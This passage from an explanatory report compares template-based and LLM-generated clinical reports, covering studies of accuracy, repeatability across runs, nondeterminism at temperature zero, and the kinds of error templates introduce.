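Suppose each evaluator scores both systems, and the researchers compare the scores on each criterion with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired ratings. For each evaluator, the test takes the difference between the two scores. It ranks these differences by size and checks whether the ones in favour of the template outweigh the ones in favour of GPT-4. If the systems were really equal, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. Eight evaluators can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns of preference, all equally likely. The two most extreme patterns are the ones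 in which all eight prefer the same system. The smallest possible p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference, is therefore

2 / 256 = 0.0078.

That is well below the usual threshold of 0.05. But researchers who test nine criteria have nine chances of a false alarm. If the criteria were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

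0.05 / 9 = 0.0056.

The smallest possible p-value is above the corrected threshold. If Zhou and colleagues tested their scores this way, they could not have found a significant difference even if all eight evaluators had preferred the templates on all nine criteria. A ninth evaluator would have lowered the smallest p-value to 2/512 = 0.0039, which is below the threshold, but a significant result would have required all nine to agree. Ties raise the smallest possible p-value because the standard test discards an evaluator who gives both systems the same score. With seven evaluators left, it is 0.0156.

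A less strict correction, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg method, would allow a significant result if the evaluators were unanimous on at least two criteria. Researchers can also get smaller p-values by counting every rated report as a separate observation, but several ratings from one therapist are not independent.

The study is therefore weak evidence either that templates write better reports than GPT-4 or that the two are equally good. For a clinic, the most useful finding may be that the evaluators gave templates higher scores for fluidity, because people often assume that template text will read badly.

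### Handing coded steps to a language model

A larger experiment used automatic checks instead of evaluators. In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) studied short messages about sleep for users of a wearable or bedside sensor system. All three work for Eight Sleep, which sells sleep products. They tested six models on 280 "user-nights", each one night's data from one user.

In the main system, code does the analysis and the LLM only writes the text. The code compares the night's measurements with the user's baseline, ranks the findings to decide which one to report, and checks which explanations the user's log supports. It puts the results in a short brief for the LLM, which writes a title, a main message and a suggestion in a fixed output structure. On one night in February 2026, for example, the user slept for 7 hours 50 minutes. The code selected heart-rate variability,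 the variation in the time between heartbeats, because it was 34.2 milliseconds against a baseline of 41.3, or 17% lower.

The same steps occur in the diabetes letter. Code would compare the two eGFR results, rank the kidney finding first and decide whether the record supports any explanation for the fall. Cheng and colleagues count four kinds of error, and each has an equivalent in the letter:

| Error | What counts | Example in the diabetes letter |
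| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema | The output breaks the required structure | The allergy field is missing |
| Numeric | A number contradicts the facts or has no support in them | "eGFR has fallen by 12" |
| Selection | The message is about a different measurement from the one the company's rule selects | The letter opens with HbA1c |
| Attribution | The message gives an explanation that the evidence does not support | "Metformin has reduced kidney function" |

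In one numeric error, a model wrote that the user had slept 5 hours 47 minutes, "down 1h 38m" from average. The average was 6 hours 56 minutes, so the true drop was 1 hour 9 minutes.

The numeric error rate is a percentage of the numbers in the messages, while the other rates are percentages of messages. A message can contain several numbers, so the share of messages with a numeric error can be higher than the numeric error rate. If each message had four numbers and errors occurred at random, then at an error rate of 16.9% per number, about half the messages would contain at least one wrong number.

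Cheng and colleagues compared their system with two in which an LLM does the whole task in a single call. The zero-shot version receives the raw data, the output structure and the rules for writing a message. The few-shot version adds tables of the measurements, example messages, explicit selection rules and instructions to keep numbers faithful to the data. They then replaced the coded steps in their own system with LLM steps, one at a time, leaving the others in code. This second experiment is more informative because it shows which step goes wrong when an LLM takes it over.

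The table gives simple averages across the six models.

| Design | Numeric errors | Selection errors | Attribution errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code analyses, LLM writes | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| LLM does everything, zero-shot | 24.5% | 80.2% | 11.2% |
| LLM does everything, few-shot | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |
| LLM takes over comparison | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| LLM takes over ranking | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
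| LLM takes over attribution | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| LLM prepares the brief | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |

Schema errors were rare in most designs, but 32.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero-shot messages broke the required structure. Adding examples and instructions eliminated those failures but barely changed the average rate of numeric errors. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B made far more numeric errors in the few-shot version than in the zero-shot version.

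When the LLM made the comparisons, code still ranked the findings, but it often selected the wrong one because the findings contained the LLM's mistakes. Selection errors ranged from 15.0% with GPT-OSS-120B to 76.8% with GPT-5 nano. Similarly, if an LLM calculated the fall in eGFR for the diabetes letter as 4 instead of 9, the result would not meet rule 1's threshold of 5. Even with both rules working as written, rule 2 would not trigger a request to review the metformin dose, and the letter would be wrong.

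When the LLM did the ranking, nearly all its numbers were correct, but about two-thirds of the messages were about the wrong measurement. This error rate was surprisingly similar across the six models, from 62.5% to 71.8%, even though Sonnet 4.6 cost more than 30 times as much to run as GPT-5 nano. The prompt may have described the rule ambiguously, which would mislead every model in a similar way. If so, a clearer prompt might remove many of these errors.

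Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the six models tested, gave unsupported explanations in 43.6% of messages, while GPT-5 nano, the cheapest, did so in 10.3%. Models that write better may be more likely to supply a reason for a bad night, though the experiment did not test this. In a clinical report, an unsupported explanation could lead a doctor to stop the wrong drug.

The last row is perhaps the most useful to a developer. In that setup, code calculated the numbers, selected the finding and checked the explanations, and the LLM then only had to turn the results into a brief for a second LLM call. Even so, numeric errors rose from 0.7% to 4.8% and attribution errors from 0.5% to 10.7%. Attribution errors also rose to between 7% and 9% when the LLM took over comparison or ranking. Some of the increase may therefore come from adding an extra LLM step, whatever its task.

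### How far the sleep results reach

The main system gets a perfect selection score by design, because the evaluation checks its choice of measurement against the same rule its code uses to make that choice. A selection error by an LLM is a departure from Eight Sleep's rule, and the LLM might sometimes have picked a measurement more useful to the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their experiment as a test of how well LLMs preserve an existing system, and do not claim that the system makes the best clinical choices. They did not ask any users or clinicians to judge the messages.

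The numeric score may also favour the coded system. The evaluation looks up each number in a bank of facts. If an LLM working from the raw data correctly calculated a number that was not in the bank, the check could count it as unsupported. The published rates do not separate these numbers from real errors, such as the wrong drop in sleep time.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 280 nights, because the nights came from only 20 people. The models were GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all small or mid-range. The best models of December 2026 would probably make few mistakes in comparing two numbers, so the 16.9% is likely out of date for a clinic that can afford them. It is less clear that they would give fewer unsupported explanations, since the more expensive models in this experiment did not.

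Cheng and colleagues report in their abstract that the main system cost less than both single-call versions, but in their full results the few-shot version was cheaper with all six models. With Sonnet 4.6, for example, the few-shot version cost $0.0189 a night and the main system $0.0218. The case for coding the analysis is therefore its accuracy, since the main system cost about 10 to 40% more than the few-shot version.

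Despite these weaknesses, the difference in consistency matters for a clinic. If the doctors have agreed that a fall in eGFR goes first, code will put it first every time. The six models had a comparable rule in their prompts but broke it in most messages. Cheng and colleagues expect the same division of labour to suit explanations of laboratory results and reports on chronic disease, but they have not tested it on either.

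### Having a language model write the rules

An LLM can also write the code before any patient data arrives, and the code then produces the reports without the LLM. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compares this approach with having the same model, Llama 3 70B, write each text directly. The comparison also includes a version of BART, the older model behind Babylon's Note Generator, that was trained further for the task.

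The data came from WebNLG, a general collection of short facts paired with human-written sentences. For example, the facts (Mozart, birthplace, Vienna) and (Mozart, birth year, 1756) go with "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna". For each example, the LLM wrote a rule, a short piece of Python code that had to produce the sentence and work for other people, places and dates. The software ran the code and compared its output with the human sentence. If the code failed, the LLM received the faulty output or the error message and could correct the code twice, then start over once. This produced 3,408 rules in just under seven hours. A typical rule has five lines, and a programmer can read it.

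Five specialists in language generation then checked 75 texts from each system without knowing which system had written them.

| Texts with this error | LLM writes the rules | LLM writes the text | Fine-tuned BART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor hallucination, such as a misspelt name | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Major hallucination | 13% | 7% | 33% |
| Omission | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical wording | 13% | 19% | 16% |
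| Repetition | 3% | 3% | 7% |

The rules produced significantly fewer major hallucinations than BART, but more than the same LLM writing directly (about 10 texts compared with 5). The difference from the LLM is small enough that it could easily be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that text from rules is automatically more accurate, especially if an LLM wrote the rules and nobody has read them.

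Warczyński and colleagues also report that the rules beat the LLM on two of three automatic scores. The clearest difference was in BLEU, where the rules scored 42.5 and the LLM 38.3. BLEU measures how many word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. This is weaker evidence than the human check, because the LLM had written the rules to reproduce sentences from the same collection, so their output would resemble the references. Llama 3 may also have seen the test texts during its original training, which would favor the LLM.

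The software accepted a rule if its output was within five single-character changes of the human-written sentence, which would be too lax for a hospital. Changing "risen" to "fallen" takes only four, so a rule that reversed the direction of a result could pass. For the diabetes letter, a rule would have to produce the exact approved sentence.

The number of rules is another problem. To cover more combinations of facts, the LLM also invented training examples and wrote rules for them, which added about 110,000 rules. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 1,800 hours. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that errors in the invented examples contributed to the hallucinations. The extra rules also improved the BLEU score by only 0.3%, so a clinic would do better with a few rules that its doctors can read.

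The main advantage of the rules was that they could be corrected after the test. The researchers picked five texts with hallucinations and asked an experienced programmer to fix the rules behind them without AI tools. Each fix took three minutes on average, all five texts were then correct, and the automatic scores for the other texts did not fall. The finished rules were also much faster, producing the whole test set in three seconds on an ordinary processor, while the LLM needed an hour and 46 minutes on a graphics processor.

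Llama 3 70B is a 2024 model, and the smaller models the researchers tried wrote worse rules. Current models are far better at programming and would probably write better rules. They would also write better text directly, so it is unclear which approach would improve more.

### Near misses in hospital data

No other study in this group compares a template with an LLM on clinical data, though two came close. In *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs*, Tavolara, Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied reports about immune cells at the Mayo Clinic. Pathologists there write a report interpreting each panel of 34 results from flow cytometry, a laboratory method for counting different types of cell. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on up to 13,515 of these panels and their reports.

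One study compared an LLM with pathologists and with a program that assembled each new report from old ones. The program was not an automatic template, because it reused earlier interpretations instead of filling approved sentences by rule. In the main test, the laboratory values did not support 69.9% of the program's comments on cell types, compared with 3.4% of the LLM's and 3.8% of the pathologists'. Some of the pathologists' unsupported comments may have been correct, since they sometimes had information about the patient that was not in the laboratory panel.

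The LLM compares less well with pathologists who write more consistently. Two of the pathologists had agreed on a common style, and only 1.0% of their comments were unsupported, compared with 3.1% for the LLM trained on their reports.

Before this LLM saw a panel, a program converted each number into a phrase such as "mildly decreased" or "significantly increased". The model therefore achieved its low error rate without having to judge the size of a change. The LLM in Cheng and colleagues' main system did not have to judge this either.

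Those phrases would also have made a template easy to build. A rule could print each abnormal result with its phrase, and barring bugs, it would never omit or misdescribe one. But the reports would be tedious, because the median number of abnormal results was seven among panels with any abnormality. Pathologists do not mention them all. To match the pathologists' reports, the developer would need rules for which results to leave out.

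Because the LLM learned from examples which results to include, it included common abnormalities much more reliably than rare ones. Across the versions of the model, the correlation between how often an abnormality occurred and how often the model included it was between 0.75 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A template has no such bias, because a rule works equally well however rarely it is needed. But developers have to anticipate the rare cases, and BT-Nurse's developers did not anticipate the small breathing tube.

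In the study, one pathologist used the LLM's drafts for 20 cases and finished the reports 29% faster on average. The pathologist rated 17 drafts as perfect and the other three as helpful, yet found minor hallucinations in seven drafts and a significant one in another, so at least five of the "perfect" drafts contained a hallucination. Ratings of coherence or presentation, like those in the speech therapy comparison, may likewise be high even when a report contains factual errors, so a comparison needs a separate check of each statement against the data.

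The second study that comes close to this comparison is *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), which concerns children with suspected appendicitis. The researchers used a fixed template to turn each child's structured record into a note, then had an LLM rewrite the note to sound more like a doctor's. This gave them a template text and an LLM text for the same patients, but they created the texts to test whether software could extract the data again and did not compare them as reports.

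### Reading the comparisons together

There is little evidence that either templates or LLMs are better overall. Only Zhou and colleagues had clinicians compare template and LLM versions of the same clinical report, and their study was too small to show whether one was better. The other comparisons used messages about sleep, general facts or a program that reused old reports. None used the strongest models available in December 2026.

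The results agree most closely on arithmetic. When code had already made the comparisons, LLMs introduced few factual errors in the wording. Errors affected 0.7% of numbers in the sleep messages and 3.4% of comments on immune cells. Cheng and colleagues found far more errors when LLMs had to compare the raw measurements themselves. The two percentages measure different things and come from different models, but the results support giving the LLM "eGFR has fallen by 9" rather than two values to subtract.

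There is less agreement about whether code should also write the sentences. Templates did slightly better with the speech therapists, and the LLM produced slightly fewer major hallucinations in general text, but neither difference is statistically reliable. A clinic can defend using template wording for its diabetes letter because doctors can approve every sentence in advance, but it cannot yet cite a trial showing that the letters are more accurate than a current LLM's.

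## Testing whether the same patient data gives the same report

If an LLM writes a letter twice from the same patient record, the second version might not mention the missing potassium test, even if the first did. A doctor who checks only one letter would not see this difference. Testers therefore need to run the same record many times, and check whether the letter changes when they alter something that should make no difference, such as the order of the fields.

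### Five tests

| What changes | A test with the diabetes letter | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Send the invented record again and again | The facts stay the same |
| The wording of the input | Write "1,000 mg" for "1 g", or move the allergy field to the top | The facts stay the same |
| The software or model | Keep a set of records with their letters, and rerun them after every update | Only the intended changes appear |
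| The patient | Change the age to 59, then separately change the new eGFR from 52 to 60 | The first change alters only the age. The second removes the fall in eGFR and the request for a dose review. |
| The site or clinician | Send the record through each clinic's copy of the software | The letters match unless a clinic has a reason to differ |

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of LLMs (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes two terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Repeatability* is agreement under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is agreement under different conditions that the testers chose in advance, such as new wording or another site. Researchers seem to have published far more on repeated runs than on similar patients or different sites.

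After an update, testers should compare the letters one patient at a time, because totals can hide changes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two identical runs in which GPT-5.4 decided which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review. The runs disagreed about 94 records, although their totals were similar, with 493 kept in one and 509 in the other. A pass mark can also hide differences. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports that an LLM agent can file a materially different medical order on each run and still receive the same benchmark verdict every time.

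Some products, such as the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested, have no visible version number. A clinic may not know when they are updated, so it would have to repeat its tests on a schedule.

### Three ways to score agreement

The strictest score is the share of pairs of runs with identical text. For *k* runs there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so

identical-text rate = identical pairs / [*k*(*k* − 1)/2].

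Ten runs give 45 pairs of letters. If nine letters are identical and one differs, 36 pairs match and the match rate is 80%. This rate is easy to calculate, but a change from "risen" to "increased" counts as a failure.

The second score measures similarity of meaning. Software converts each report into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then treats two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

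cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the length of arrow *a*. A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. The score is the average over all pairs of runs. Shyr and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result, which makes the numbers look better. An average cosine of 0.86, for example, becomes 0.93.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) used this rescaled score in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, each 30 times in the original wording and 30 times in each of five rewordings. The average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97. Oddly, GPT-5 scored higher across rewordings than across repeats of the same question. This is probably because the score for rewordings compares only the averages of the 30 embeddings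 for each version of the question, and averaging cancels out much of the random variation. A high score across rewordings therefore cannot show that rewording is harmless for an individual report.

Embeddings also describe a text as a whole, so two long, otherwise identical notes can get a similarity score close to 1 even when one has "No known allergies" and the other has "Allergic to penicillin".

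The third score avoids this problem by checking facts one at a time. Testers list the facts that the report should contain and mark whether each run states them correctly. Then

fact agreement = average over all facts of (pairs of runs that agree on the fact) / [*k*(*k* − 1)/2].

Testers also have to look for statements that are not on the list, or they will miss fabrications that appear in only some runs.

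For example, an LLM might write the diabetes letter three times. The first two letters are identical, but the third uses different words and doesn't mention that the potassium test is missing. One of the three pairs is identical, so the identical-text rate is 33%. Five of the six facts agree in every pair and the potassium statement agrees in one pair of three, so fact agreement is (5 + 1/3)/6, or 89%. Only the fact-by-fact check shows the clinic that the third letter left out the potassium statement.

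Even a very high score for individual facts can leave many reports incomplete. If a report should contain 20 facts and each survives a run with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that the report is complete is

0.99²⁰ = 0.82.

Two runs both produce a complete report 67% of the time (0.82²), and ten runs all do so 13% of the time. For 95% of reports to be complete, each fact would need a probability of about 0.9974 of being included.

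The assumption of independence is doubtful, since an LLM might almost always keep the eGFR but often drop the allergy line. If it always kept 19 facts and kept the twentieth 82% of the time, the share of complete reports would still be 82%, but the developer could fix the problem with a single check for that fact.

### Twelve models writing the same notes

Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, ran the largest repeated-run test on clinical notes. They had 12 LLMs each write ten notes from each of 112 transcripts of role-played consultations, using the same prompt and a list of headings. They set the temperature to 0 and chose the other sampling settings to make the output as predictable as possible.

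They used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts, to measure how similar in meaning the runs were to each other and to an expert's note. The table gives the median across transcripts.

| Model | Identical pairs | Similarity between runs | Similarity to expert's note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100.0 | 83.9 |
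| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Mistral Small | 62% | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 98.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 96.3 | 86.7 |
| Mistral Large | 9% | 97.8 | 84.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4% | 96.1 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0% | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |

Carandang and colleagues named Llama 3.1 70B the most reliable overall, with Mistral Small second, but the margin is small. Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced its own notes more exactly and was only 0.3 points further from the experts' notes.

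They also concluded that all 12 models were stable in meaning, because every median score was above 96. That conclusion is too strong, since they did not check whether the notes kept individual facts, and a note that leaves out an allergy can still score almost as high.

An older study, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), counted the correct facts in three notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote for each of 14 simulated consultations. On average, 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes and nearly 30% in only one or two, which leaves about 17% that were never correct. The notes were not fully independent, because the researchers requested all three in the same chat, so the model's input for later notes included the earlier ones.

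### Current models

All these models are now old, and there seems to be no 2026 repeat of the 12-model study on clinical notes. The nearest evidence is from medical device documents. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) asked seven commercial models whether documents met a regulatory requirement. Each model had to return a label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", with a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times a day for two days in October 2026. The table shows how many prompts gave differing results on the first day when sent through each developer's own service.

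| Model | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 3 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 70 |

On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The cited passages changed at least as often as the labels, so a doctor who saw the same conclusion twice might see different evidence cited for it.

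A zero in the table is weak evidence of stability. If each run had a 45% chance of a change, five runs would still show no change about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ = 0.05). To rule out a 5% chance of change with the same confidence, a tester would need 59 identical runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but it changed one between the two days, although the model name stayed the same.

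Suzuki also tested each model through a second service. With the same model version and settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its text on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service but on two through Amazon's. A hospital that tests a model through one service should therefore test it again before switching to another.

Suzuki asked for a temperature of 0, but the OpenAI models and the two newer Claude models rejected the setting, and Google's models ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at 0, and its labels still changed.

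### Why the text can change at temperature zero

At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same input should give the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why it often does not. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

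The differences between reports start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An LLM does an enormous number of such additions for every word it writes.

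Rounding makes results differ between runs only if the order of the additions changes. That order can depend on the *batch*, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The processor splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so the amount of other traffic can alter the last digits of a probability. This usually has no effect on the text, but if "risen" and "increased" are almost equally likely, it can swap them, and the model then bases every later word on a different sentence. Many engineers blamed the processor's parallel cores, which can finish in a random order, but the lab repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

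Caching, like batching, can change the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines servers that reuse calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. This reuse changes how much text the server processes in one pass, so the answer can differ even when requests run one at a time. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that engineers have to control the server's scheduling and cache as well as its arithmetic.

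Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 Feynman texts were then identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. Newer methods reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026), which pads the calculations to control their sizes, processed 15 to 324% more text than the batch-independent method in the same time.

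Suzuki tested the batch-independent method on a private server with another downloadable model, Gemma 4 31B. With the method, all 350 outputs were identical even when eight requests ran at once. Without it, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on five. The method added 18% to the running time. It also didn't guarantee the same results across different types of graphics processor, since moving the whole system from one type to another changed 34 of 776 labels. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside it has reproduced the result.

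These fixes need control of the server, which a clinic using a commercial service does not have. The clinic can still store each letter instead of generating it again. That keeps the patient's record stable, but it does not make the next patient's letter more predictable.

### How reports from templates vary

An automatic template with fixed wording gives the same letter for the same patient data unless someone changes its rules, as clinics sometimes do. If one clinic raises the eGFR threshold in the diabetes letter from 5 to 10, the invented patient's fall of 9 no longer reaches it. That clinic's letter has "eGFR is 52" and no request for a dose review, while the original template produces a warning about the fall and the request. Updating the template can create the same difference within one clinic.

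Reports from fill-in templates vary more, because clinicians edit the text. In *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization of radiology reports*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2023) analysed 747,393 reports that University Hospital Basel produced between 2011 and 2020. Two of the hospital's departments introduced templates in January 2016. The researchers used software to turn each report into 20 numbers and then into a point on a two-dimensional map, and measured how widely the points for each type of report spread around their centre.

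| Report type | Template | Spread in 2014 | Spread in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types with templates | Mixed | 21.9 | 15.9 |
| MR angiography of the leg arteries | Radiologist picks items from menus | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| CT of the abdomen and pelvis | Normal findings already filled in, open to editing | 18.0 | 17.9 |
| CT of the head | None | 33.2 | 33.1 (in 2018) |

The templates reduced the spread by 27.4% overall, but the reduction depended heavily on how much freedom they gave radiologists. Menus made the angiography reports nearly uniform, while the editable template for abdominal CT made almost no difference by this measure.

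The spread of reports also changed from year to year after the templates arrived. Between 2018 and 2019, it fell from 11.5 to 2.5 for leg angiography and rose from 14.9 to 16.4 for abdominal MRI. New template versions, local edits and changes in radiologists' habits could all have contributed, but the study does not separate their effects.

The 27.4% is a rough figure. The hospital introduced the templates together with a policy against vague words such as "prominent", so the templates may account for only part of it. Some of the spread also reflects real differences between patients. The spread also depends on which map is used. For the 2019 reports on abdominal and pelvic CT, it is 17.9 on one map and 24.2 on another. A cleaner test would be to give several radiologists the same scan and compare the facts in their finished reports.

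### Consistent but wrong

An LLM can be consistently wrong, like the diabetes template whose reports never included a request for a dose review for a steady eGFR of 28. In the 12-model study, Llama 3.2 1B typically wrote identical notes in all ten runs, but they were the furthest from the experts' notes. GPT-4o mini's notes were the closest, although it typically wrote a different note each time. Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between their consistency scores and GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy on medical exam questions.

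A note can also be internally consistent and still be wrong. Brake and Schaaf (2024), in *Comparing Two Model Designs for Clinical Note Generation*, tested one small model that wrote three sections of a note together against three models that wrote one section each. Five reviewers read 80 notes and judged that the injured body part stayed the same throughout in 96.5% of the notes from the single model and 88% of those from the separate models, so writing the sections together evidently helped. But the reviewers did not see the transcripts, so they would have rated a note with "left foot" in every section as consistent even if the patient had hurt the right foot.

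The most worrying kind of consistency is giving different patients the same report. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, call this "template collapse", although the models they tested write reports directly from chest CT scans, without templates. Most findings are absent from most scans, so a model can learn that a stock description of a normal chest is usually a safe choice. One model, CT-CHAT, gave the same normal report for 28.9% of test cases. Radiologists' most common report covered only 0.8%.

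The four existing models in the study mentioned 0 to 9% of the rarest abnormalities when they were present, compared with 19 to 30% of the most common ones. Their reports still scored well for radiology style. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues built an alternative in which a separate detector looks for 18 types of abnormality and an LLM then writes up the results. It mentioned 63% of the rarest abnormalities. But on average about 40% of the abnormalities it reported were present, compared with 49% for CT-CHAT, so it would give radiologists more false alarms to check.

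A repeated-run test cannot detect template collapse, because a model that writes the same report for every patient gets a perfect score. Testers also need to run the system on data from patients who differ in clinically important ways and count how often their reports are the same.

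## Errors that templates make

A template can put the same false sentence into many patients' records, much as the chest CT models gave many patients the same normal report. With a fill-in template, this usually happens because a clinician leaves in text that does not fit the patient. An automatic template runs without a clinician, so its errors come from its rules or from the data.

### Six kinds of error

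| Error | How it happens | Example with the invented patient | Template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default-text error | A clinician leaves prewritten text in a note without checking it | "Feet: normal sensation on testing" stays in the note, though nobody tested the feet | Fill-in |
| Stale text | Text or data from an earlier date appears as current | May's "eGFR 61, continue metformin" stays in the new note | Both |
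| Wrong field or unit | The software reads the wrong field, or prints the right number with the wrong unit | "HbA1c is 65%", after the laboratory switches to millimoles per mole | Automatic |
| Missing data printed as normal | The rules have no separate branch for an empty field | "Potassium is normal" | Automatic |
| Unforeseen case | The patient's situation fits none of the rules, and the software applies one anyway | A hospital has paused the metformin, but the letter lists it as current | Automatic |
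| Missing key fact | Every statement is true, but the template has no place for the fact that matters | A blood sugar letter covers HbA1c and metformin but not the fall in eGFR | Both |

The sentence about the feet is false even if the patient's feet are healthy, because it reports a test that nobody did. Radiology has more obvious cases. Francis (2019), in *Structured reporting*, warns that a template can leave "Uterus: No masses" in the report of a patient who has had a hysterectomy, or "no gallstones" in the report of someone with no gallbladder. Other doctors will probably guess what happened, but patients now read these reports too. A radiologist who had to explain such an error in an ultrasound report wrote in the magazine Diagnostic Imaging that nobody should expect patients to recognise a proofing mistake.

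The potassium error can come from a rule that seems to cover every case. Suppose a developer writes a rule that prints "outside the normal range" if potassium is below 3.5 or above 5.3, and "Potassium is normal" otherwise. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, comparing a missing value with a number gives "unknown" rather than "true" or "false". The condition is therefore not met, and the software prints "Potassium is normal" for a test that nobody did.

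A range check would catch "65%", because no patient has an HbA1c that high. Swapped fields are harder to catch. If the software reads the two eGFR results in the wrong order, the letter will include "eGFR is 61" but no request for a dose review. The number is plausible and is in the record, so only checking the dates would expose the mistake.

A reviewer cannot find a missing key fact by checking each sentence against the record, because the sentences that are there all match it. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start from the record and decide what the reader needs to know. BT-Nurse made this kind of error when it omitted the small breathing tube.

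### Errors in automatically filled text

Few researchers seem to have counted the errors that automatic templates make in everyday use. The nearest figures come from radiology, where software often fills in part of a report. Siddharth Govindan of Massachusetts General Hospital presented an audit of 8,546 examinations from 2005 to 2009, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Staff had entered the examination details in the header by hand in 46% of the reports, and software had inserted them in the rest. The error rate was 3.95% with manual entry and 1.39% with automatic entry. Software copies whatever the source system contains, so any error there is repeated in the report.

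Software can copy findings into a template very reliably. In *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, software transferred 294 findings from an AI tool for chest X-rays into a report template, and all 294 arrived correctly. With that sample size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. The test also covered only the transfer, so if the AI tool had detected something that was not there, the software would have copied that error into the report.

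Rules can also prevent mistakes that people make in routine calculations. Radiologists use TI-RADS to score thyroid nodules. They give points for a nodule's features, add them up, convert the total to a risk category, and use the category and the nodule's size to decide what to recommend. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues at Duke University compared four templates, which according to Diagnostic Imaging ranged from free text to a fully structured form with software that added the points and inserted the recommendation. Errors in assigning points, adding them, choosing the category and making the recommendation all became less frequent across this range. The automated template was also the fastest, with a median of 180 seconds compared with 210 to 240 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The radiologist still has to describe the nodule, and if the description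 is wrong, the software will calculate the total from the wrong points.

### Notes and observed examinations in two emergency departments

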